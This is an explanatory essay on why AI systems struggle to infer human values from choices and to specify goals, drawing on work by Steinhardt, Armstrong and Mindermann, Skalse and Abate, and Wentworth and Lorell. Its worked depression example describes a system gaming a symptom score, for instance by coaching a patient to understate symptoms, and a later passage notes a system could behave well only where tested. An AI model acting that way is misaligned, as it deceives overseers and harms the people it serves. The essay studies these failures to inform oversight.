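The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* how a model can predict choices well and still be wrong about the values behind them. He starts with the favourable case, where some setting of the model's parameters matches the process that produced the data. In that case, a method that aims only at accurate prediction will find the true setting, given enough data and some technical conditions.

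When the model is misspecified, no setting of its parameters is true, and the setting that predicts best depends on which data the researcher collected. Steinhardt illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. If the curve is y = x², the best line has a slope of 1 for data spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, and a slope of 5 for data spread evenly between 2 and 3. Collecting more points in either range would not resolve the difference, because the curve has no single slope.

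A person's preferences seem different, since she may really have them even if the researcher's model is wrong. Steinhardt calls it "a notational sleight of hand" to fit such a model anyway and treat the variable labelled "utility" as her actual utility. The variable takes whatever values help the model predict, and these may not match her preferences. A psychologist who labels a factor "depression" risks the same mistake. Steinhardt adds that there may be no utility function that can represent her preferences. For example, if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can rank the three options as she does.

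In his main example, people prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data on their purchases do not include the temperature. If something else in the data happens to vary with the temperature, the model may use that to explain the choices instead. Its estimates of what people want may also become less certain, or it may assign hot and cold drinks more similar utilities so that chance can account for the variation.

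Suppose a man buys the cold drink 90 per cent of the time on warm days and 10 per cent of the time on cool ones, and that half the days are warm. Overall he buys it half the time, so a Bradley-Terry model that leaves out temperature gives both drinks the same reward. The model correctly predicts his total purchases for the year, but it implies that he is indifferent, when he has a strong preference on any given day. In a heatwave, its prediction of 50 per cent will be far too low.

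In a follow-up essay, Steinhardt and Evans apply the argument to people's plans and mistakes. They imagine Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task and does it on the last. If she were fully rational, she would do it on the first day or never, because delay only makes the outcome slightly worse for her. One algorithm modeled her as rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did the task, the algorithm treated all her choices as noise, and its estimate returned to about where it had started. A second algorithm allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

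They also imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers she enjoys boring work will predict her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A system that infers her actual goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. Selecting for accuracy would then favour the system that is wrong about her values, and an assistant that relied on it might find her more boring work.

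Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that in real life, the details of how a person works would show whether she is pursuing a goal or enjoys the work itself. They think this is reasonable, but warn that simple models have sometimes outperformed ones that seemed closer to the underlying mechanism. For years, language models that treated a sentence as a string of words predicted the next word better than models that used its grammatical structure.

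### Predicting choices in other circumstances

Steinhardt's remedy is to ask for good predictions in many counterfactual situations as well as the one that produced the data. In the drinks example, the model would have to predict what the man buys in a heatwave, in a cold spell, or after the price of one drink doubles. It would then have to be right about any feature of his utility function that could affect what he does in one of these situations.

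This is a much better standard than fit to existing data, for the same reason that a treatment's effect on each symptom tests a common cause better than the correlations between symptoms do. It would expose the model that left out the temperature. Steinhardt admits that it is less clear how to train a system to meet it, since nobody observes most counterfactual situations. A reader who works on causal inference objected that counterfactuals don't get around misspecification, because predicting them requires a model that can also be wrong. The objection seems right as long as the predictions remain untested, but a shop can test its predictions by changing its prices and recording what people buy.

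Another reader replied that a sufficiently capable AI system would not be stuck with a bad model, because it would try alternatives until one fitted. That might well solve the drinks problem, as the system could work out that the weather matters. But it would not be enough to identify people's values, because more than one set of values would fit even perfect predictions of their choices in every situation.

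### Why behaviour fits any set of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that an algorithm already knows what a person would do in every situation. They call this her policy. They then divide the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which is the procedure that turns her rewards into actions and includes all her biases. A pair is compatible with her policy π if:

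p(R) = π

They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy anyway. If a man eats chocolate every evening, he may love chocolate and choose sensibly, or hate it and choose as badly as possible. More generally, three odd pairs fit anyone's behaviour exactly:

| Planner | Reward function |
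|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Follows a fixed list of actions and ignores rewards | 0 for everything |

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of such alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any compatible pair contains enough information to work out the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be. A preference for simplicity therefore favours them over an account in which the man enjoys chocolate, wants to lose weight and has limited willpower.

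Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, they still fit it when the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back, and this change makes the program barely longer. A system that adopted the reversed rewards would predict the man's behaviour perfectly but work against everything he wanted.

These results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reasonable languages are not like this. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the odd ones, because an account of human biases would need a lot of detail and people disagree widely about what is rational. But the result about reversed rewards doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show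 that simplicity alone can't identify people's values from their choices.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone. The Bradley-Terry model includes one such assumption, that people more often choose what they value more. If we assumed instead that they more often choose what they value less, the same data would fit equally well with every reward reversed.

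This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the one between Spearman's and Thomson's theories of intelligence, because those theories predict different results from training. No experiment on the man's behaviour could distinguish between the pairs in the table. Evidence about how his brain produces his choices might count against some of them, since the theorem covers only behaviour. Even then, a researcher would have to decide which brain processes count as wanting something. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on what went on in his mind, which a video doesn't show.

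### How much a small error matters

Any practical method has to assume some planner, and the assumption will be at least slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues found that a slight error can in theory make the inferred reward function badly wrong, but usually doesn't in practice. They proved that, for tasks with a continuous range of actions, there is always a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the algorithm assumes but whose reward function it gets badly wrong. The proof changes this person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

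Under two further assumptions, they proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c is larger when choices determine the reward more precisely. If c is 0.5, a divergence of 0.01 limits the error to 0.04. A model of human behaviour that halves the divergence also halves this limit. If c is 0.01, the same divergence of 0.01 allows an error of up to 2.

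One assumption is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, roughly means that once increasing a reward has made an action less attractive, increasing it further never makes that action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues think this holds for many natural biases, but they give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

They also ran experiments in which simulated people crossed a grid towards a goal while either underestimating the chance of slipping off course or caring too much about the near future. Ten real people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. In every case, the inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed behaviour came closer to the real behaviour. But each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the pad. In the main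 test with real players, the researchers improved the assumed model by mixing in a policy trained on those players' games, and nobody has a comparable shortcut for human values in general.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that more than one reward function usually fits the data equally well, that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that the numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor measure of error. For example, a reward of 0.01 for tea and 0 for coffee is numerically close to a reward of 0 for tea and 0.01 for coffee, but a machine maximizing the first would choose tea and a machine maximizing the second would choose coffee. They instead measure the distance between two reward functions by comparing how they rank possible ways of behaving,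 from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the reverse.

By this measure, small errors about behaviour can produce large errors about values. The tea drinker chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time and the coffee drinker 49.75 per cent, so a tiny mistake in recording their choices could reverse the inferred ranking. Skalse and Abate proved that such errors are possible under every model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, including the standard model of people as noisily rational.

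Their results about discounting are more surprising. Suppose a man cares 0.9 times as much about a reward if it comes one step later, and he is indifferent to visiting a café. If an algorithm wrongly assumes that his discount factor is 0.91, it could infer that each visit gives him a reward of 910 on arrival and −1,000 one step later, because these cancel at 0.91 (910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0). At his real discount factor, the same rewards make a visit worth 10, so a machine that used them would keep sending him to a café he doesn't care about. Skalse and Abate proved that however small the error in the discount factor, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of any error about what actions lead to. Errors about how noisy a person's choices are don't cause this problem, because they change the size of the inferred rewards but not the ranking.

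These findings don't contradict Hong and colleagues' theorem. Skalse and Abate ask what an algorithm can guarantee whatever the true reward function is, including strange functions with huge payoffs that cancel. They accept that excluding such functions might avoid some of their results, as long as the true one is still allowed. Hong and colleagues exclude much of the ambiguity in advance and look at the average error. The theorem's guarantee can be very weak. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, four possible actions and rewards no larger than 1, the formula allows a divergence of 8.9, but even completely random choice could never diverge from a person's behaviour by more than 1.4.

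Hong and colleagues' optimism seems justified for a narrow task with one or two unknown quantities, but much less so for human values as a whole, where nobody knows which reward functions to exclude. Inferring values from chatbot raters' choices falls between these cases. Raters compare two finished answers, so errors about discounting matter less, but when a rater only slightly prefers one answer, it is still easy to infer the opposite preference.

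### Preferences that form when someone asks

So far we have assumed that people have a reward function to recover, but some preferences seem to form, at least partly, when someone asks about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and other research in which question order affected how people assessed their own values. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

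A realist can say that each buyer already had a price in mind for the chocolate and that the digits distorted it. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the effect this way, as a bias in the planner. But a buyer may instead have had no price in mind and made one up from the digits. A single offer fits both accounts, so it would help to test the same buyer on different occasions with different starting numbers. If her offers drift towards one price, she probably had some stable preference that the numbers obscured. If they stay near each starting number, she is probably making up a price each time she is asked.

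Even then, part of her preferences could be stable. Suppose a high number doubles what she offers for everything. She still ranks the goods in the same order, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to her choices between goods would give the same rewards. Only her choices between goods and money would change. One could therefore be a realist about her ranking while being an instrumentalist about her prices.

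### One reward function for people who disagree

Developers usually fit one reward model to the choices of many raters. This combines the raters' values, even though, as Hong and colleagues point out, reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan and colleagues, examines what happens when feedback depends on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. Both the temperature in Steinhardt's example and the rater's identity are hidden context.

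Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning then amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win against the alternatives. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 per cent prefer B to C and C to A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
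|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

B has the highest total, so a Bradley-Terry model gives it the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of raters will prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do.

B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40 per cent rank A last. But if the developer had left out C, A would have won by 60 to 40. The reward model's ranking of A and B therefore depends partly on which other answers the developer chose to compare. It describes a population's choices under a particular procedure, and it need not describe the values of anyone in it.

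The method also gives raters who understand it a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent who like A best falsely say that they prefer C to B, B's total falls to 80 and C's rises to 100, so A wins with 120. The inferred reward will then misrepresent their preferences, even if the model correctly describes how honest raters choose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data affects how people judge the answer. When they tried this on chatbots, the method identified hidden context and made the chatbots significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around their safety training. However, a wide range does not show what is missing. Half the raters might always dislike an answer, or every rater might like it on some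 days and not on others, and a developer who doesn't know which rater made which choice can't tell these two cases apart.

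## Specifying values when their referents are uncertain

An AI system could know exactly what a person valued and still be unable to provide it. Suppose a woman wants her grandmother's ghost to be happy. Sending her comforting signs would not help, because she wants the ghost to be happy, not just to believe that it is. But if there are no ghosts, the system can't make one happy. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which also uses ghosts as an example. The latent variables in people's world-models feel to them like pointers to things in the world, and the problem is to find out what, if anything, they point to.

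### Values that depend on a world-model

People mostly care about things they infer, such as other people's feelings, and not about the light that reaches their eyes. Wentworth therefore treats human values as a function of latent variables. In his simplified model, a person chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = average of u(Z), given the action and her world-model

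Z stands for the latent variables in a person's world-model, and u(Z) is how much she values them. She wants u(Z) itself to be high, but her choices can reflect only her estimate of it. Suppose u is 1 if her friend is happy and 0 if he isn't, and his smile makes her 80 per cent sure that he is. An AI system could raise her estimate from 0.8 to 0.95 by making him happier or by teaching him to smile more convincingly.

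Wentworth imagines someone ranking possible worlds from pictures that a system shows her. In one world a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but none of the pictures shows it, so she ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. She gives low ranks only to worlds where the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system might infer from her rankings that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

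Asking her to rank the system's actions instead would not solve this. She can't predict all their effects, and some actions may be missing from her world-model, as genetic engineering was missing from a premodern thinker's. Watching her behaviour would not be enough either, because she may care about the happiness of people she will never affect, and her choices would not reveal this.

The system should therefore aim at the things she values, not at her estimate of them, but this requires those things to exist. Premodern physicians attributed melancholy to an excess of black bile, a bodily fluid that does not exist. Suppose one of them asked an AI system to reduce her patient's black bile. If the system adopted her world-model, it would recommend purges and mispredict their effects, but if it kept its own, more accurate one, it would find no black bile to reduce.

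Steinhardt's argument concerned a different error, in which the AI's model of a person is misspecified and a better model would correct it. In the pointers problem, the person's own world-model is misspecified, and the developers can't choose a different one. The system could represent all the physician's beliefs correctly and still be unable to determine what would count as giving her what she wanted.

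The choice between the two world-models is less stark than Wentworth suggests, because an accurate world-model can include the physician and her beliefs, just as a historian can explain what black bile meant without believing in it. The system could then work out that she wanted less black bile because she wanted her patient to recover, and help with that directly. This works when the mistaken variable is only a means to something real. But the woman who wants the ghost to be happy may value its happiness for its own sake. On learning that there are no ghosts, she might want to honour her grandmother's wishes instead, or she might stop caring, and the system could not work out which from facts about ghosts.

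### Values compared to a fictional character

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later argued that a person's values are themselves fictional in a sense. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they imagine a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle, which exists nowhere else. Viewers can still predict that a shiny spot on it will be there later, and they can discover a scratch they had missed. Wentworth and Lorell argue that people can similarly learn about their own values only through the reward signals in their brains, which act as a kind of screen. The values are "a thing" to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes those signals. They accept that the signals might have no such description, in which case a sceptic about values would be right.

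This is close to Dennett's standard for a real pattern, with reward signals in place of questionnaire answers. The standard applies to the valuing and not to the things valued, so a friend's happiness can be real even if a woman's valuing of it is only a pattern in her reward signals. The comparison with fiction therefore doesn't solve the pointers problem, but it explains how people can be wrong about what they value. Someone who thinks she values power may feel unexpectedly squeamish when getting it means hurting others. If she would have felt this way all along, she has learned something about her values. If pregnancy or ageing alters her reward signals for years, her values have changed. A rush from a drug is more like half the television screen turning blue, which viewers would attribute to the television and not to the squirgle.

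One of several objections from readers was that values are not the same as reward. Rats usually dislike very salty water but seek it out when they are short of salt, and saying that they value a stable internal balance throughout is more informative than saying that their values have reversed. Wentworth and Lorell's standard can accommodate this, since a single valuation may well describe the signals more compactly than two separate ones. A second reader pointed out that people can do very unrewarding things, such as going on hunger strike, and suggested that the useful fiction is the self, not its values.

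The objection about drugs is harder to answer. Some people say a drug has hijacked their reward system, while others say they love it. According to the reader who raised this, the difference is whether a person likes the idea of herself pursuing the drug. If so, we can't decide which signals are faulty without first judging what she wants to be like, and we can't judge that from how compact the description is.

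Influence from other people creates a similar difficulty. A child whose friends admire hard work may come to find dutiful work rewarding, while the same child with different parents might have come to love puzzles. An AI system that talked to someone every day could also change what she found rewarding, and her new reward signals might have an equally compact description. The standard would then imply that she had new values, but it would not determine whether the system had done anything wrong.

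### Latent variables that translate between world-models

Some latent variables seem to have referents that very different minds could find. Wentworth's example is a tree, because even an alien could notice that examining one tree tells you about others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) try to state when this is guaranteed, and they list psychology's factor models among their motivating cases.

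They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that explains why X₁ and X₂ are associated, but the two variables may be different. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the variable is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: Alice could work out the variable from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone.

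The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. A physicist can estimate it very precisely from any small region of the gas. Once she knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing more about the motion of the molecules in one region from their motion in a distant one.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable must determine it. By redundancy, Alice's variable equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so Alice's variable can take only one value for each value of Bob's.

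Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, if Alice's variable mediates, this result is guaranteed only if her variable is also redundant. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₂ can't vary with X₁ once X₁ is fixed. For the result to hold, Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob might equally use X₂, so her variable must also be a function of X₂.

The mediation condition is local independence, with X₁ and X₂ as the indicators. Redundancy resembles factor determinacy but is stricter, because each part of the questionnaire must determine a person's value on the latent variable without the others. In a ten-item questionnaire with loadings of 0.7, all ten items together account for 91 per cent of the variance of η, each half for 83 per cent and a single item for 49 per cent. With forty such items, each half accounts for 95 per cent. A psychologist who wants her latent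 variable to be approximately natural should therefore compare large groups of items. Wentworth and Lorell give similar advice about dice, where treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500 gives a better guarantee than treating each roll separately.

Approximation is unavoidable in practice. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a post from June 2026, describes two identical copies of a coin toss, one of which is replaced with a fresh toss 1 per cent of the time. The copies still agree 99.5 per cent of the time, but no informative variable can be determined with certainty from each copy alone.

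Continuous variables raise a further difficulty. The sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, considers two normally distributed views of the same thing. When the views are almost identical, any variable that fully explains their agreement still contains about half a bit of information that one view can't supply. Data that come in two equal batches illustrate why. However large the first batch is, adding the second halves the variance of the estimate, which corresponds to a gain of half a bit.

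This is less of a problem for psychological measurement than it sounds. In the forty-item questionnaire, adding the second half reduces the typical error in a person's score from 0.22 to 0.16 standard deviations. With 400 items, it reduces the error from 0.07 to 0.05. The gain is about half a bit both times, but the second is too small to matter to a clinician. The problem is also smaller for coarser questions. Wentworth and Lorell imagine Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most flips in each batch were heads. The second batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether most flips in the first were heads.

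A natural latent need not be a common cause. Suppose Alice thinks people either have or lack a disease that produces a long list of symptoms. Bob thinks the symptoms cause one another so strongly that people are nearly always either well or depressed. If all the links between symptoms are equally strong, either half of the list shows which state a person is in, and within each state the symptoms are nearly independent. Alice's disease and Bob's network state would then translate into each other, although Bob's world-model contains no separate cause. A natural latent is therefore good evidence of a real pattern, but it doesn't settle whether a common cause or a symptom network produces that pattern.

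### Where natural latents fall short

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions, and its conclusion can fail if they disagree even slightly. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a cable that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that it works, and Bob is almost certain that it outputs noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty. One reader replied that this is the right result, because Alice and Bob expect very different things. Wentworth and Lorell later found a way to construct natural latents that limits the problem, though they call the limit mediocre.

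A person and an AI system are also likely to disagree about predictions in the cases where the pointers problem is worst. Someone who believes in ghosts, for example, expects different noises from an old house than an AI system does, so the theorem guarantees nothing about how her concept of a ghost relates to anything in the system's world-model.

It is also unclear whether the concepts people care about most are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, another post from June 2026, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for usually discussing gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes a list of concepts on which to test the mathematics, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. Readers suggested harder ones, including chairs and honesty. Chairs vary greatly in shape and may have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. Honesty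 may apply only between agents who communicate with each other. An ant trap makes ants carry poison home as food, but few people would call it dishonest. The reader who suggested honesty worried that if a very capable AI system related to people as people relate to ants, honesty might not apply to how it treated them.

A concept can also be natural in one environment and not in another. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* notes that language models have learned mostly from human-written text rather than from observing the physical world. Such a model may represent how people write about depression without representing what happens to depressed patients. Similar representations in several AI systems are weak evidence of a shared referent if the systems learned from much the same text.

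Wentworth accepts that the theory is incomplete. In *The Plan* (2025), he calls natural latents a major foothold, but says they explain more about which information matters than about how a mind should represent it. They also don't supply the laws that relate one high-level variable to another, such as the gas laws. A system would need those laws to predict how a treatment for depression would affect everything else.

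### An AI system told to reduce depression

Suppose a clinic tells an AI system to reduce the depression of a patient called Nora. The system can talk to her, recommend medication to her doctor and suggest changes to her daily life. She scores 20 on the Hamilton scale, which counts as moderate depression. Suppose also that the hybrid model is true of her, so an underlying illness produces some of her symptoms and the symptoms also keep one another going. The system could aim to lower her score, weaken the illness, move her symptom network out of its depressed state, or make her better by her own considered judgement. Each row below describes one possible outcome.

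| What the system does | Score falls | Illness weakens | Network recovers | Nora judges herself better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a sleeping pill | Yes | No | No | No |
| Recommends a drug for the illness | No | Yes | No | No |
| Persuades her to stop visiting her sick father | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Helps her to start painting again | No | No | No | Yes |

The Hamilton scale has three insomnia items, each worth up to two points. If the pill removes all six points, Nora's total falls to 14 and her depression counts as mild. But her low mood, guilt and fatigue can still sustain one another, and she feels no better. A system whose only goal was to lower the total could also coach her to understate her symptoms.

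The drug weakens the illness, but Nora now lies awake worrying about her sleep, and the worry and insomnia can continue without the illness. The drug also upsets her stomach, which raises her score. A real system would also have to identify the illness. Because of factor indeterminacy, more than one variable would satisfy the equations of a model fitted to her symptoms. If no underlying illness existed, the system would be like the physician's assistant looking for black bile. It could still lower its estimate of the illness, most easily by changing whichever symptoms affected the estimate most.

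When Nora stops visiting her father, her stress falls far enough for her symptoms to clear up. She is still vulnerable to the illness, and on reflection she regrets not having been with him. A system that measured only the state of her symptom network would count this as a complete success.

Painting doesn't change Nora's sleep, her fatigue or her score, but she feels that her life is worth living again and says this was what she wanted from treatment. Her judgement seems the best of the four targets, since the treatment is for her benefit. But it isn't safe for a system to pursue without limits, because depression may lead her to believe she doesn't deserve to feel better, and a persuasive system could talk her into being content with no improvement. Calling her judgement "considered" is meant to exclude such influences, but someone has to decide which ones to exclude. The same difficulty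 arose over whether a drug reveals a person's values or distorts them.

Doctors usually don't need to choose between these targets, because most treatments that help with one help with the others. A change in one target is more likely to leave the others unchanged when a system searches through many possible actions for the easiest way to change that one. The clinic could get a warning of this by checking whether items that normally give redundant information still match. Before treatment, Nora's sleep and mood items might indicate similar levels of depression. After the pill, they would indicate different levels, just as item-level effects can reveal that a drug has not acted through a common cause. The mismatch would show that the total no longer meant what it had before, but not what the system should aim for instead.

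### Ways to specify the goal

Researchers could try to find the referent before giving the system its goal. This worked for general paresis because doctors could treat the syphilis that caused it and test for it directly. Such a target is hard to satisfy by accident. Wentworth hopes to do something similar inside AI systems by finding a suitable concept among those a system has learned and directing the system's planning towards it.

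Readers of *The Plan* raised two main doubts about this. The first was that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind, so an AI system might not have learned them in a usable form. The second was that values may be so scattered through a mind that replacing them would be about as hard as building a new one. Another reader was more hopeful, because people can easily work out what they would do if they had very different goals, which suggests that the ability to plan is partly separate from the goals it serves. Depression poses a more basic problem, because the diagnosis may cover several conditions. Finding a referent also wouldn't show that it was what Nora cared about, as the drug for her illness illustrates.

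A system could instead assign each candidate referent a probability, which would discourage it from sacrificing three targets for one. But the candidates have no common scale. Suppose that all four targets are equally probable, that the sleeping pill improves the score by 10 and nothing else, and that psychotherapy improves every target by 3. The average improvement is then 3 for psychotherapy and 2.5 for the pill. If the clinic counted the score in half-points, the pill would improve it by 20 and psychotherapy by 6, and the averages would be 5 for the pill and 3.75 for psychotherapy. The clinic could avoid this problem by allowing only actions that made no target worse, but it would then have to reject an effective antidepressant that upset patients' stomachs in the first week. Assigning probabilities also fails if the list of candidates is wrong, as it would have for a premodern physician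 who was unsure which of the four humours caused melancholy but certain that one of them did.

A system that people can correct requires less knowledge at the start. Nora could tell it that sleeping better was not what she had meant, and her doctor could stop the treatment. Such a system can also adapt when people learn more and give up an idea like black bile. Correction seems the best protection against a mistaken referent, but it works only if people notice the mistake in time. The woman ranking pictures of possible worlds could not object to a genocide she never saw. Nora could object to losing her visits to her father, but by then he might have died. If the system also influences what she wants, her failure to object is weak evidence that it has done well. A clinic would need people to check what the system did and how, without relying on the system's own account.

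Developers already state values in written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. People outside a company can read such a document, criticize it and compare it with what the system does, which they can't do with the numbers inside a reward model. Ordinary words are also more dependable than the pointers problem might suggest. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have identified most of the possible referents before hearing the words. Wentworth and Lorell add that current neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people can recognize.

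But a written principle is uncertain wherever its words are. "Act in the patient's interest" doesn't specify whether Nora's interest depends on her symptoms or on her own view of her life. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution uses words such as "good" in their ordinary sense and leaves open whether they refer to anything definite. This avoids building a doubtful theory of ethics into the system, but leaves the system to interpret the words in cases that nobody foresaw. Training also may not produce a system that follows the document, since a system could behave as the text requires wherever developers test it and differently elsewhere.

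One could write the principle indirectly, telling the system to pursue whatever people would value if they knew more and had thought for longer. A reader of *The Plan* considers this necessary because how people's values develop depends on the kind of minds they have. But the reader doubts that an AI system would learn this concept unless someone taught it, or that anyone knows how to direct a system towards it. In Nora's case, the system would also have to predict what she would think after a recovery she has not had.

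Written principles and correction can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A clinic could instruct the system to help patients recover in ways they would endorse on reflection, to report each symptom separately, and to consult the patient and her doctor before recommending anything hard to reverse. These instructions would rule out treating a lower total as success and give Nora a chance to object before she gave up her visits, without anyone first having to settle what depression is. But if Nora thought she had recovered and her doctor disagreed, the clinic would still have to decide whose judgement counted.
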